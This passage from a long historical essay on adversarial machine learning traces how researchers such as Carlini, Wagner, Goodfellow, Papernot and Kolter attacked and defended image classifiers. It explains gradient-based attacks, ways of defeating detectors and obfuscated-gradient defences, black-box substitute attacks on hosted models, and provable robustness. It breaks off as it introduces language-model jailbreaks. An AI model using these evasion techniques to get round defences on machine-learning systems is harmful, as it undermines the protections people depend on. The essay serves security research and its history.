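Here Z is the vector of raw scores. If the network gives "7" a score of 12 and the target "1" a score of 9, then f is 3, and it falls to 0 when the two scores are equal. The number κ is usually 0. A larger κ pushes the target's score further above the others, so the network misclassifies the input with more confidence.

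Carlini and Wagner compared seven versions of f, and the quality of the results varied by a factor of three. Most earlier attacks had used the standard training loss, which depends on the probabilities. Its slope is tiny near the original image and hundreds of thousands of times steeper near an adversarial example, so no single value of c suits the whole search. Raw scores change at a fairly steady rate, so using them avoids this problem and also gets around distillation.

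The constant c sets the balance between the two goals. If c is too small, the attack barely changes the image and never reaches the target class. If c is too large, the attack changes the image more than necessary. The attack finds a good value by binary search, repeatedly halving the range of candidates.

The attack replaces each pixel value with ½(tanh(wᵢ) + 1) and searches over wᵢ, so that any value of wᵢ gives a pixel within the permitted range. The search uses Adam, a common method for training neural networks. Plain gradient descent found equally good solutions but took longer.

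Earlier papers had measured the size of a change in three ways, and Carlini and Wagner built a version of the attack for each:

- **L₂** is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two images. Gradient descent can minimize it directly.
- **L₀** is the number of changed pixels. The attack runs the L₂ version, restores the pixel that contributed least and forbids further changes to it. It repeats this until it can no longer reach the target.
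- **L∞** is the largest change to any pixel. Penalizing only the largest change makes the search swing back and forth between pixels, so the attack penalizes every change above a limit and lowers the limit by 10% each time it succeeds.

All three versions succeeded on 100% of the MNIST and CIFAR-10 images they tried against distilled networks. Distillation raised the average L₂ change from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST, and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. The paper describes the L₂ results as slightly worse than on undefended networks, which understates the near doubling on CIFAR-10. But in their later work, even a change of 1.1 on CIFAR-10 was imperceptible.

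In the original paper, higher temperatures had given better protection. With the old attack on MNIST, the success rate fell from 91% at T = 1 to 24% at T = 5 and 0.5% at T = 100. With the new attack, the temperature had almost no relation to the size of the change needed to fool the network (a correlation of −0.05). Raising the temperature had made the old attack fail more often without making the network more robust.

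Carlini and Wagner also attacked the distilled network without using its gradients. They built adversarial examples on an undefended network, setting κ to 40 so that it misclassified them with high confidence. Nearly all of these examples fooled the distilled network too. Papernot and McDaniel accepted in *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) that attackers could now evade the defence, and proposed a revised version.

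### A rejection from a security conference

The attack was so simple that Carlini and Wagner at first thought little of it and planned to send it to a workshop. Carlini explains in the 2022 essay that the workshop then postponed its deadline, so they instead submitted to Euro S&P, the European counterpart of IEEE S&P. One early reviewer wrote a single sentence, which Carlini recalls as saying that this wasn't a computer security paper and they should resubmit it to a machine learning venue. Another called the paper uninteresting. The final reviewers found "no real insights" and no clear motivation for studying the security of machine learning.

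He no longer has the early reviews, which annoyed him, so the first of these rests on his own recollection. Still, the decision is surprising, since IEEE S&P had recently published the defence that the paper broke. IEEE S&P also published the attack paper, in 2017. According to Carlini, by 2022 it was the sixth most cited paper ever to appear at a computer security conference.

Carlini attributes part of the paper's success to its explanations. The paper introduces its new attacks only about a third of the way through. He and Wagner had been learning the subject only a year earlier, so they remembered what a security researcher needed to be told.

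### Ten ways to detect an adversarial example

Since nobody could make networks classify adversarial examples correctly, other researchers tried to detect and reject them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner tested ten such methods from seven papers. They took their three levels of attacker knowledge from the Cagliari group's 2013 paper, so by then they knew at least some of the earlier work.

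An attacker at the lowest level doesn't know the detector exists. Even against this attacker, six of the ten methods did much worse than expected, merely because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack than the designers had. One detector caught 99% of examples from simple attacks. Against the Carlini-Wagner attack it caught 81%, while wrongly rejecting 28% of ordinary images.

At the highest level, the attacker knows the detector's parameters and searches for an image that fools the classifier and the detector together. This attack defeated every method to some degree. Five methods made the attacker's task no harder, three made it slightly harder, and the other two helped only on simple datasets.

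One method relied on a statistical difference between normal and adversarial MNIST images. The difference was real but came from how the dataset was made. The digits are centred, so the border pixels are almost always black, and the attacks had brightened them slightly. CIFAR-10 photographs have no such border, and the method detected no difference between normal and adversarial images there.

The hardest method to beat used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. The detector ran each image through the network 30 times and rejected it if the answers varied too much. Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the examples. They then looked for images that fooled many randomly altered copies of the network at once, and the success rate rose to 98%. On CIFAR-10, this took changes about five times larger than before, but they were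 still invisible. Carlini and Wagner call the dropout detector the only one of the ten methods they did not completely break.

The paper ends by contrasting ordinary machine learning, where a higher score on a single benchmark is a useful result in itself, with security, where a defence also has to withstand adaptive attacks. Few of the ten methods Wagner and Carlini examined had been tested against such attacks, and the code for seven of them was unavailable even on request.

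Wagner gave a keynote on the subject that October at CCS, a security conference in Dallas. Synced's *David Wagner on Adversarial Machine Learning at ACM CCS'17* reports that he jokingly called the talk a "kindergarten level introduction". He said that no effective defence was known, and that training on adversarial examples could do no more than improve robustness.

The same conference published *MagNet* (2017), a defence that rejects images unlike normal data and adjusts the rest to resemble it more closely. Carlini and Wagner broke it within weeks, in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* (2017), with an attack that needed only slightly larger changes to the images. They also broke two other defences in that paper, using an existing attack without modification.

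### The defences at ICLR 2018

ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, accepted nine papers for 2018 that claimed, without mathematical proof, robustness against attackers with full knowledge of the model. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) tested all nine defences in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. Anish Athalye was at MIT, and Carlini and Wagner were still at Berkeley.

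Seven of the nine defences depended on gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and the seventh partially, within the limits each paper had set for the attacker. They dealt with three causes of masking.

Some defences include a step that has no useful gradient. For example, rounding each pixel to black or white gives a gradient of zero almost everywhere, because a small change to a grey pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same. Athalye and colleagues attacked such defences with a technique they named Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). It runs the real rounding step to calculate the network's answer, but calculates the gradient as if that step left the image unchanged. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong, but following it over many iterations still leads to an adversarial example.

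Other defences change the image at random, which makes any single gradient unreliable. The attack averages the gradient over many random changes, a method that Athalye had developed with MIT colleagues the year before. A stronger attack of this kind, which one defence's designers had dismissed as "computationally impossible", reduced that defence's accuracy to 0%.

The remaining cause is a long chain of calculations that makes the gradient shrink to nothing or grow out of control. The attack avoids the chain by searching over a different set of variables.

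Some of the defences had reported high accuracy under attack:

| Defence | Reported accuracy | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse encoding of pixel values, plus training on adversarial examples | 80% | 30% |
| Rebuilding the image from clean patches, and similar transformations | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% |
| Moving the image towards more probable ones (PixelDefend) | 46% | 9% |

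The defences used different datasets and limits, so the rows aren't comparable. For the model in the first row, training on adversarial examples without the special encoding gave about 50%, so the encoding had made the model weaker.

That simpler method is adversarial training, which the machine learning researcher Ian Goodfellow and colleagues had proposed in 2014. Aleksander Mądry's group at MIT developed the version tested here, which creates its training examples with an attack that takes many small gradient steps. It kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and Athalye and colleagues could not disprove its claims. Mądry's group had already run all the checks for gradient masking that the new paper recommended. For example, an attack that takes many small steps should beat one that takes a single step, and an attack with no limit on the change should always succeed. If either check fails, the attack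 is probably stuck and the measured robustness is unreliable.

### Thirteen more defences

Researchers responded to these papers by testing more of their defences against adaptive attacks. In 2020 Carlini, by then at Google, co-wrote *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* with Florian Tramèr of Stanford, Wieland Brendel of Tübingen and Mądry. They estimated that the share of defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. To see whether the better testing had worked, they chose thirteen recent defences from the main machine learning conferences.

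The team got around all thirteen defences. Its attacks didn't always reduce accuracy to zero, and the team acknowledged that some of the underlying ideas might still help, but most of the defences gave no more protection than the model they were built on. The attacks used no new techniques and were simpler than those the designers had tried. The designers had often made the mistake of reusing an adaptive attack that had broken an earlier defence, without adapting it to the new one.

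The team contacted the designers of every defence before submitting the paper. All but one group replied, and those that replied agreed that the attacks worked. Code was available for all thirteen defences, another improvement on 2017.

In *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, Carlini (2020) writes that he had expected clear progress and was disappointed that the defences failed in the same way as before. Several came with long arguments that they didn't rely on gradient masking, and those arguments were wrong. He gives three reasons for the lack of progress. People from machine learning find it hard to adopt a security mindset, and conferences that receive 50 to 100 defence papers don't have enough expert reviewers. Researchers also have little incentive to break a defence they have spent six months building, since they probably couldn't publish the result.

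### Sabre

If the main problem were a lack of security expertise, reviewers at a security conference should have caught these mistakes. In 2024, IEEE S&P accepted Sabre, a defence that filters an image before passing it to a classifier. Sabre claimed to be three times as robust as the best existing defence.

*(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* (Carlini, 2024) shows that a defence paper accepted at that conference contained an impossible result. The defence paper reported over 60% accuracy on MNIST when an attacker could change every pixel by 0.5, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Such an attacker can turn every image into the same grey square, and since there are ten digits, no classifier can then do better than about 10%. The defence paper also reported higher accuracy under attack than without one. The year before, IEEE S&P had accepted another defence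 paper with impossible results, and that one allowed pixel changes of 2.5 on the same scale.

The cause was a mistake in the test code. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, found that Sabre's original evaluation used BPDA, a 2018 technique for defences without a useful gradient. Sabre had a useful gradient, and BPDA replaced it with a much worse one. When Carlini changed the single line that did this, accuracy on MNIST fell below 5%, and to 0% with more attack steps. It also fell to 0% on CIFAR-10.

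The authors accepted this result but released three more versions of the code, with components their paper hadn't described. Carlini attacked each by changing one line. The second version kept most of its accuracy on MNIST, but only because it rounded every pixel to black or white, and rounding alone does better. The third version's accuracy fell to 0% on CIFAR-10. Following the gradient made the fourth version more accurate, so Carlini added a minus sign to reverse direction, and accuracy dropped to 4%.

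The authors replied that by "adaptive attack" they had meant choosing the most effective of several existing attacks for each image, and that an attack designed specifically against Sabre was outside the scope of their paper. They also argued that Sabre removes noise from ordinary images as well as attacked ones, which could explain the higher accuracy under attack. Carlini answered that, if so, leaving the image unchanged would be a stronger attack than any they had used.

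### What surprised a security researcher

Carlini describes the move in a talk to AI alignment researchers, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, and introduces himself there as "a computer security person". He was surprised by how easy it is, in principle, to find a neural network's failures. Attacks use the same procedure as training, so anyone who can train a model can also attack it.

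Gradient descent can't find bugs in compiled software, so people have to look for them one by one. A researcher used to that work would expect finding the flaw to be the hard part. With neural networks, this standard method finds flaws automatically unless something interferes with it, and most of the defences Carlini broke did so unintentionally.

This also explains why he and Wagner chose gradient descent in 2016, when other researchers were inventing elaborate rules for choosing which pixels to change. In the 2022 essay, Carlini argues that a complicated attack is hard to repair when a defence stops it, whereas gradient descent is simple and well understood. He thinks even his and Wagner's attack was too complicated, since the extra components improved it by only about 5% each. Researchers later preferred a simpler version by Mądry's group.

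### Whether security training explains the results

There is good evidence that Carlini brought the habit of attacking published defences with him from security, where it was common. It was almost unknown in research on image classifiers. He attacked published defences in his software papers just before the move and in his neural network papers just after it. He says he had "accidentally perfectly prepared" by spending the first half of his doctorate learning to write attack papers.

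However, the habit explains his choice of target better than it explains his success. Distillation failed because of how softmax treats large numbers, and the attack that broke it depended on a well-chosen loss function and a standard training method. Carlini and Wagner had to learn all of this from machine learning.

Security training also didn't always prevent the mistakes. Distillation had authors trained in security, including McDaniel, and two of the ten detection methods came from a paper he and Papernot co-wrote. Security conferences accepted distillation, MagNet, Sabre and the impossible defence of 2023. The reviewers at Euro S&P didn't agree that breaking a neural network was security research.

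A background in security wasn't necessary either. Biggio and Roli came from pattern recognition, and their group had exposed a similar illusion in malware detection in 2013. Brendel and Mądry came from outside computer security and helped break the thirteen defences of 2020. Mądry's group also tested its own defence properly in 2018, when most others did not. Practice at breaking defences probably matters more than a background in security, since many security researchers have never broken one. But Carlini's career alone can't separate the two, because he acquired both at the same time from the same supervisor.

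He credits the 2016 paper mostly to luck. Deep learning had just become popular, and researchers knew enough about adversarial examples to make a start, while plenty of easy ideas remained. He believes that if he hadn't written the paper, someone else would have done it just as well.

That is plausible for a single paper, and it may well explain the number of citations, but it is less convincing for the work that followed. By 2024 Carlini had broken more than 30 published defences. By his own estimate, hundreds or even thousands of other people could have done the same, but few tried. That year he offered to buy dinner for anyone who broke the next defence at a top security conference before he did. He left out machine learning conferences because they accepted too many defences.

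## Google Brain, 2014 to 2019

Carlini joined Google Brain in 2018, as soon as he finished his doctorate. In *career update*, he calls it a dream job and by far the best place for open research on the problems he thought most important. The laboratory already employed machine learning researchers who had come across adversarial examples while studying how neural networks behave, and security researchers who had spent years protecting ordinary software.

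### From strange mistakes to machine learning security

Until about 2013, image classifiers made so many ordinary mistakes that another was not surprising. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, a lecture to a workshop at IEEE S&P, Goodfellow (2018) says this is why most machine learning researchers had taken no interest in adversarial examples. Once classifiers began to match people on several benchmarks, a mistake on an almost unchanged photograph needed explaining.

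Christian Szegedy, a deep learning researcher at Google, found such mistakes while investigating the properties of neural networks. His attack starts from an image x and looks for the nearest image x′ that the network f assigns to a chosen class t:

minimize ‖x′ − x‖₂, subject to f(x′) = t, with every pixel of x′ between 0 and 1.

Ian Goodfellow counts as ML-trained because he did his doctorate in machine learning at Montreal, supervised by Yoshua Bengio. He co-wrote "Intriguing properties of neural networks," which appeared online in late 2013, and coined the term "adversarial examples" for it. The earliest written record he has of Christian Szegedy's discovery of these examples is a 2012 email from Bengio. He describes the Cagliari group's gradient attack, published earlier in 2013, as concurrent work.

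Szegedy's attack was slow. It also looked for the smallest possible change, so merely rounding the pixels to the 256 levels of an ordinary image file could sometimes undo it, as Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, point out. Goodfellow's own attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y)).

Here J is the training loss, y is the correct answer and ε is the most that any pixel may change. If the loss were linear in the pixels, changing pixel i by ε in the right direction would raise the loss by ε·|∂J/∂xᵢ|. The attack changes every pixel at once, so these increases would add together. Even a small MNIST digit has 784 pixels, so many slight increases can add up to a large one.

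The method was fast enough to produce new adversarial examples throughout training, which made adversarial training practical. In some early experiments, this training also improved accuracy on ordinary images, so defending a model and improving it looked like the same task. Alexey Kurakin, a colleague at Google Brain, applied the method repeatedly in smaller steps. *Adversarial Vision Challenge* (2018) credits him with showing that adversarial examples can exist in the physical world, and with the first adversarial training on the scale of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

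By September 2017, Goodfellow was presenting the subject much as a security researcher would. In slides from that month, Goodfellow (2017) followed a model from its training data to its output and marked where an attacker could poison the data, recover private information from the trained model, alter an input or steal the model. RSA Conference, a security industry event, describes him in its speaker biography *Ian Goodfellow* as the leader of a Google Brain group on adversarial techniques. KIBM's *Ian Goodfellow* lists "machine learning security and privacy" among his interests.

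### The security researchers

Martín Abadi and Úlfar Erlingsson devised control-flow integrity with Mihai Budiu and Jay Ligatti in 2005, ten years before Carlini and his co-authors attacked its strictest form. Abadi and Erlingsson later worked at Google, where they joined Goodfellow and Nicolas Papernot in research on training models with private data.

Papernot came from Patrick McDaniel's systems security group at Penn State. He held a Google fellowship for doctoral students in security and worked at Google Brain before moving to the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, an AI research institute there. He has also kept a post at Google DeepMind.

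He also kept his standing in security. IEEE names Papernot and Cristina Nita-Rotaru as programme chairs of its 2026 Symposium on Security and Privacy, responsible for choosing the papers. The 2027 call for papers lists Papernot and Michelle Mazurek first in an otherwise alphabetical committee list, so they are almost certainly that year's chairs.

### Attacking a model through a copy

Papernot was still at Penn State when he, McDaniel, Goodfellow, Jha and two others attacked classifiers hosted by three companies. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) assumes an attacker who can send images to a model and see only the label it returns. The attacker doesn't know what kind of model it is and has no large set of labelled images.

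The attack works as follows:

1. Collect a few suitable images, such as ten of each handwritten digit.
2. Send them to the target and record its labels.
3. Train a substitute network on the labelled images.
4. Use the substitute to create new images, ask the target to label those too, and train the substitute again. Repeat this several times.
5. Build adversarial examples on the substitute with the fast gradient sign method, then send them to the target.

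The fourth step keeps the number of queries manageable. Nobody can query every possible image, and when the team tried random noise, the substitute failed to learn. Instead, they made one new image from each existing one:

x_new = x + λ · sign(∇ₓ F_c(x)).

F_c is the substitute's score for class c, the label the target gave x, and λ is a step size of 0.1. The new images lie in directions where the substitute's answer is changing, so the target's labels for them help locate the boundaries between classes. The collection doubles each round, so 100 images become 800 after three rounds and 6,400 after six. A refinement generates new images from only a random sample of the collection in later rounds, which reduces the queries for ten rounds from 102,400 to 3,600.

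The last step depends on transfer. An adversarial example that fools one model tends to fool others trained for the same task, as Szegedy's paper had reported. The substitute doesn't need to be very accurate, as long as its boundaries resemble the target's. In a test on traffic signs, a substitute with 60% accuracy produced examples that transferred at least as well as those from one with 71%.

The team uploaded MNIST images to MetaMind, a company that trained neural networks for its customers, and the resulting digit classifier misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial examples. The rate was 78.72% when the team started from 100 digits they had drawn with a laptop trackpad. Amazon's model misclassified 96.19% and Google's 88.94%, each after 800 queries and with a simpler substitute than a neural network. With 2,000 queries and the refinements, the rate for Google's model rose to 97.72%.

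These high rates come from an easy case for the attacker. All three models only had to recognize MNIST digits, and they already misclassified 5% to 8% of the unaltered ones. Amazon's was a simple linear classifier, which is especially hard to protect. The attack could also change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, which leaves a digit readable but makes the change easy to see. On a digit classifier that the team trained, raising the limit on pixel changes from 0.25 to 0.5 increased the share of examples that transferred from 22% to 85%.

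The attack also revealed gradient masking. The team trained a model to resist changes of up to 0.15 and then attacked it with changes of 0.3. Attacks using the model's own gradients succeeded 10% of the time, while examples built on the substitute succeeded 39% of the time, even though they required much less knowledge of the model. Training against changes of 0.3 removed this advantage. The 2017 published version reports that the substitute attack also defeated defensive distillation, which Carlini and Wagner had already broken.

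The paper's insistence on stating exactly what the attacker can see came from security, and its word for the target, "oracle", comes from cryptography. The team counted queries because a paid service may limit them and a large number could expose the attacker. They tested systems whose workings they couldn't inspect and told all three companies about the attack. The fast gradient sign method and the discovery that adversarial examples transfer between neural networks came from machine learning. Goodfellow was the only author from a machine learning laboratory.

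The division isn't exact. Papernot and McDaniel had developed their own gradient attack, which the team also tested, and it transferred about as well as Goodfellow's. The Cagliari group had trained a substitute on real files in 2013. The team's innovation was to make the training data from almost nothing. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) extended the method to other kinds of classifier.

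The Steacie Prize's 2025 award page, *Nicolas Papernot*, includes his own assessment that attacks on machine learning "were no longer a hypothetical threat". The experiment supports the narrower claim that an outsider could fool a hosted model. The models belonged to the team's own accounts, and nobody else relied on them.

### CleverHans

The CleverHans software library is named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but had learned to read the questioner's body language. Goodfellow thought that neural networks often reach the right answer for similarly wrong reasons. *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017) lists Goodfellow and Papernot as the library's maintainers. The code first appeared under the name of OpenAI, which Goodfellow had joined in March 2016. He returned to Google about a year later because most of his collaborators on adversarial examples worked there.

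The cleverhans library offers free, standard versions of published attacks. Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2016) explain in *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* that researchers needed these because, when two teams each write their own version of an attack, the team reporting higher accuracy may have a more robust model or a mistake in its attack. The report has 26 authors, including McDaniel, Carlini, Kurakin and an employee of the security company Symantec. It describes eleven attacks, from Szegedy's to the Carlini-Wagner attack, but only one defence, adversarial training.

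Much of the design is meant to make comparisons fair. Researchers should report the version they used, the attack and all its settings. If a bug fix changes any benchmark result, the maintainers treat it as a new major version, and researchers should not compare scores across major versions.

The report goes too far in telling researchers that high accuracy on a benchmark "corresponds to a robust model". Its sample result is 97.9% accuracy against the fast gradient sign method, a test that distillation would also have passed. Standard code removes one source of error, badly written attacks, but it can't supply an attack designed for a defence that didn't exist when the maintainers wrote the code. In a 2018 lecture, Goodfellow made the more limited claim that a model tested with the library is robust to the best attacks then known. In the competition report that year, he and his co-authors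 warned against relying on "even a suite of attacks prepared ahead of time".

### The NIPS 2017 competition

In the competition, Google Brain tried to avoid that problem by having independent teams write the attacks. Kurakin was the lead organizer. Teams could enter three tracks: untargeted attacks, which had to make a classifier give any wrong answer; targeted attacks, which had to make it give a particular wrong answer; and defences, which had to classify the attacked images correctly.

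Teams submitted programs rather than results, and the organizers ran every attack against every defence. They collected 5,000 new photographs for the final round and kept them secret so that no one could tune a program to them. For each batch of 100 photographs, they randomly chose the most an attack could change each pixel: 4, 8, 12 or 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. A program had 500 seconds to process a batch. Three practice rounds in August and September 2017 let teams check their progress before the deadline on 1 October.

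A defence's score was its average accuracy over the whole set of attacks A and all N images:

score(d) = (1 / |A|N) Σₐ Σₖ [d(a(Iₖ)) = yₖ],

where the bracket is 1 if defence d gives the right answer yₖ for image Iₖ after attack a, and 0 otherwise. After the competition, the organizers also calculated each defence's accuracy against whichever attack hurt it most:

worst(d) = minₐ (1/N) Σₖ [d(a(Iₖ)) = yₖ].

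The final round drew 91 untargeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defences. A team from Tsinghua University in Beijing won all three tracks.

*Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017) describes the team's entry, which passed each image through a network that estimates the adversarial changes and subtracts them. A small error left in the pixels can grow as it passes through a classifier, so the team trained this network to make the classifier's later-layer outputs for the denoised image match those for the clean image, instead of matching the pixels. The entry combined four classifiers and was trained on 14 kinds of attack.

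The team's winning attack, described in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017), modified Kurakin's method of repeated small steps. Each step follows a running total of the gradients so far:

gₜ₊₁ = μ·gₜ + ∇J / ‖∇J‖₁.

The total smooths out directions that matter only briefly or only to the model under attack, so the result transfers better to other models. For the untargeted track, the team set μ to 1, took ten steps and attacked eight models at once. This fooled the defences 78% of the time on average. The targeted version reached its chosen class only 40% of the time, and every targeted attack failed completely against at least one defence.

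The ranking of the defences depended heavily on the choice of score:

| Defence | Rank | Average accuracy | Accuracy against the worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsinghua's denoiser | 1 | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| Random resizing and padding | 2 | 92.4% | 25.2% |
| Rafael Moraes's entry | 24 | 87.2% | 53.6% |
| Best baseline from the organizers | 56 | 77.3% | 1.9% |

Moraes had the best worst-case result of all 107 defences but finished 24th. The winning defence failed on nearly nine in ten images against one of the other entries. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), which describes the baseline model, also highlights this figure. An average score counts stopping a weak attack as much as stopping a strong one, but real attackers would use the strong one.

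Even the scores in the worst-case column overstate how robust the defences were. Attackers couldn't see or query the defences, and both sides had the same final deadline, so no one could design an attack for a finished defence. A simple filter could do well under those conditions. Yerkebulan Berdibekov, working alone, came fourth by smoothing each image before passing it to adversarially trained models.

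The second-placed team argued that even attackers who knew about its random resizing couldn't completely break the defence, but Athalye, Carlini and Wagner did so in 2018.

Kurakin and colleagues considered the competition a much better simulation of real security than a test by a defence's own designers, though less conclusive than a proof. That seems fair, since independent attackers found weaknesses the designers had missed, and the organizers published worst-case scores alongside the averages that decided the prizes.

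### Which habits prevailed

In his 2018 lecture, Goodfellow asks whether the attacker or the defender moves first. If the attacker does, the defender can train on the attack and usually wins, a case Goodfellow finds little more interesting than ordinary training. If the defender does, the attacker can respond to that particular defence, which Goodfellow gives as the main reason the problem was still unsolved. Security researchers had assumed that the defender moves first at least since Saltzer and Schroeder's rule of open design.

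He also criticizes the kind of test the competition used, in which the attacker makes a limited change to a photograph, as a "toy game". It suits basic research because a small change leaves the correct answer the same, so people don't have to label every attacked image. But real attackers don't have to stay within the limit. They can put stickers on a stop sign, and once they find an image that works, they can send it repeatedly. He therefore thinks security needs its own goals. Of two models with equal error rates, he would prefer the one whose mistakes are harder to find or worth less to an attacker.

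The lecture also treats attacks as an average. To choose between a robust model and a more accurate one, Goodfellow estimates the share p of inputs that will be adversarial and compares

(1 − p) · accuracy on clean images + p · accuracy under attack.

For one defended model, the break-even point was about 7.1%. If a smaller share of inputs were adversarial, the undefended model would make fewer mistakes overall. This figure is useful to someone running a service, but it assumes that p is the same for both models. As Goodfellow concedes, attackers may prefer the more vulnerable model, and a better attack could lower the accuracy of either.

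It is hard to tell whether he acquired the security habits from Papernot and McDaniel, with whom he had worked for more than two years by then, or from watching many defences fail. Papernot's case is clearer because he came from security, where the threat model and the notice to vendors in the 2016 paper were ordinary practice, though they were rare in machine learning.

The security researchers gained fast attacks, shared code and a much larger audience, and two of them got jobs. The machine learning researchers adopted a stricter standard of proof for their tests, though their own habits still shaped the two shared products. CleverHans offered a fixed set of attacks, and the competition ranked entries by their averages. By 2019 the security researchers' view of evidence was prevailing, and that year Carlini, Papernot, Goodfellow and Kurakin helped write a joint guide to evaluating defences.

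Goodfellow left that year to become a director of machine learning at Apple. He resigned in April 2022 to protest Apple's plan to make employees return to the office, and joined DeepMind, Google's other AI laboratory, a few months later. Google merged Brain into DeepMind the following year.

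## Zico Kolter and Matt Fredrikson at Carnegie Mellon

Google Brain's attack library and competition could only measure how a model did against existing attacks. Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, at first tried to prove that no attack could succeed. Six years later, he was helping to write attacks with his colleague Matt Fredrikson, who came from computer security.

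### Two professors

Kolter finished a doctorate in computer science at Stanford in 2010 and spent the next two years at MIT, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon's Kolter Joins OpenAI Board of Directors, Safety and Security Committee*. An older university profile, *Zico Kolter*, describes research on sustainable energy and on problems in machine learning, optimization and control (the engineering of systems that steer something, such as a robot or a power grid). Kolter published mainly at machine learning conferences and counts as ML-trained. In 2024 he became head of the university's Machine Learning Department.

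Fredrikson received his doctorate from the University of Wisconsin–Madison in 2015, according to the biography *Dr. Matt Fredrikson*. His early papers were about detecting malware and extracting private information from trained models. He counts as security-trained, but he had begun attacking learned models before he finished his doctorate, so moving into adversarial robustness was a small change.

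### A proof instead of a test

Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, begin with defences that had been broken, including distillation and the ICLR papers that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner defeated before the conference finished reviewing them. They call this untenable because fooling a classifier even once could have serious consequences. They wanted a guarantee that would hold even if the attacker knew everything about the model.

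Suppose an attacker may change each pixel of an image x by at most ε. The network f can then produce any of the outputs in the set

Z(x) = { f(x + Δ) : ‖Δ‖∞ ≤ ε }.

If the correct class has the highest score everywhere in this set, no permitted attack can work. But the set has a complicated shape, and checking it exactly takes too long for all but small networks. Wong and Kolter enclosed it in a larger set with a simpler shape. If the correct class has the highest score everywhere in the larger set, it also does in the smaller one.

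The complicated shape comes from the network's units, each of which takes a number a and outputs max(0, a). The method deals with them as follows:

1. For each unit, calculate a lower limit ℓ and an upper limit u on the values a can take when the attacker changes the image.
2. If ℓ and u have the same sign, the unit either passes a on unchanged or always outputs 0, so it needs no simplification.
3. Otherwise, allow the unit any output z that is at least 0, at least a, and at most u(a − ℓ)/(u − ℓ).
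4. Find a lower bound on the correct class's lead over each other class. If every bound is positive, the image has a certificate of robustness.

For example, suppose a can be anywhere between −1 and 3. When a is 0, the real unit outputs exactly 0, but the simplified one may output anything up to 0.75. The method therefore allows for some outputs that no real image could produce. As a result, it may fail to certify a safe image, but it can't certify an unsafe one.

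The last step is a linear program, a standard type of optimization problem. Solving one for every image and every wrong class would be far too slow. But every linear program has a companion problem, its dual, and any permitted solution to the dual gives a valid bound on the original. Wong and Kolter showed that they could get such a solution from a single backward pass through a slightly modified network, much like the one already used in training.

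This made it practical to train on the bound. The aim is to minimize the worst loss the attacker can cause on each training image:

minimize Σᵢ max L(f(xᵢ + Δ), yᵢ), where the maximum is over all Δ with ‖Δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

Adversarial training has the same aim, but it estimates the worst-case loss by running an attack, so the true value may be higher. Wong and Kolter's estimate is never below the true value. The error rate under any attack within the limit, including attacks not yet invented, therefore cannot exceed the share of test images without a certificate.

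| Data (largest change allowed) | Ordinary error, standard training | Ordinary error, provable training | Error under the strongest attack tried, provable training | Guaranteed ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits (0.1) | 1.07% | 1.80% | 4.11% | 5.82% |
| Images of clothing (0.1) | 9.36% | 21.73% | 31.63% | 34.53% |
| Phone sensor readings (0.05) | 4.95% | 7.80% | 21.52% | 21.90% |

With standard training, the same attack raised the error on MNIST to 81.68%. For networks trained with the method, the guaranteed ceilings were close to the errors that real attacks caused, so the bound can't have overstated the worst-case error by much. The method is of little use on networks with standard training, where the ceiling was 100% for both the MNIST and clothing networks.

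The guarantee more than doubled the error on ordinary images of clothing. The MNIST network took about five hours to train on one graphics card, between a hundred and a thousand times as long as usual. Wong and Kolter wrote that the calculation was "completely infeasible" for images like those in ImageNet.

In *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*, Wong, Metzen and colleagues (2018) reduced the computation needed for training by estimating part of the bound from random samples. The computation now grew in proportion to the number of units rather than its square, which let them certify networks more than ten times larger than any certified before. On CIFAR-10, with pixel values changed by up to 2 on a scale of 0 to 255, their best single network had a certified ceiling of 46.1% on its error under attack and an ordinary error of 31.7%.

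Most attack papers allow changes of up to 8 on that scale. At this limit, the proven ceiling on error under attack was 78.2%, and the error on unaltered images was 71.3%. Random guessing gives 90%. Mądry's adversarially trained network had an error of 53% under the best attacks then known, but no guarantee against stronger ones. In a footnote, Wong and colleagues acknowledge the irony that a paper about scaling stops at CIFAR-10.

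Gradient masking can't inflate these results, because the proof doesn't depend on how well an attack performs. But the proof covers only attackers who stay within a set limit, and both papers acknowledge, as Goodfellow did, that real attackers don't have to. Wong and Kolter mention manufactured glasses that fooled face recognition and simple rotations that fooled image classifiers.

### Searching for jailbreaks

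Kolter had also worked on attacks by then. He was chief scientist of AI research at the engineering company Bosch, and his profile there, *Zico Kolter* (Bosch Center for AI), mentions provably robust classifiers and new attacks in physical environments. His best-known attack was on language models.

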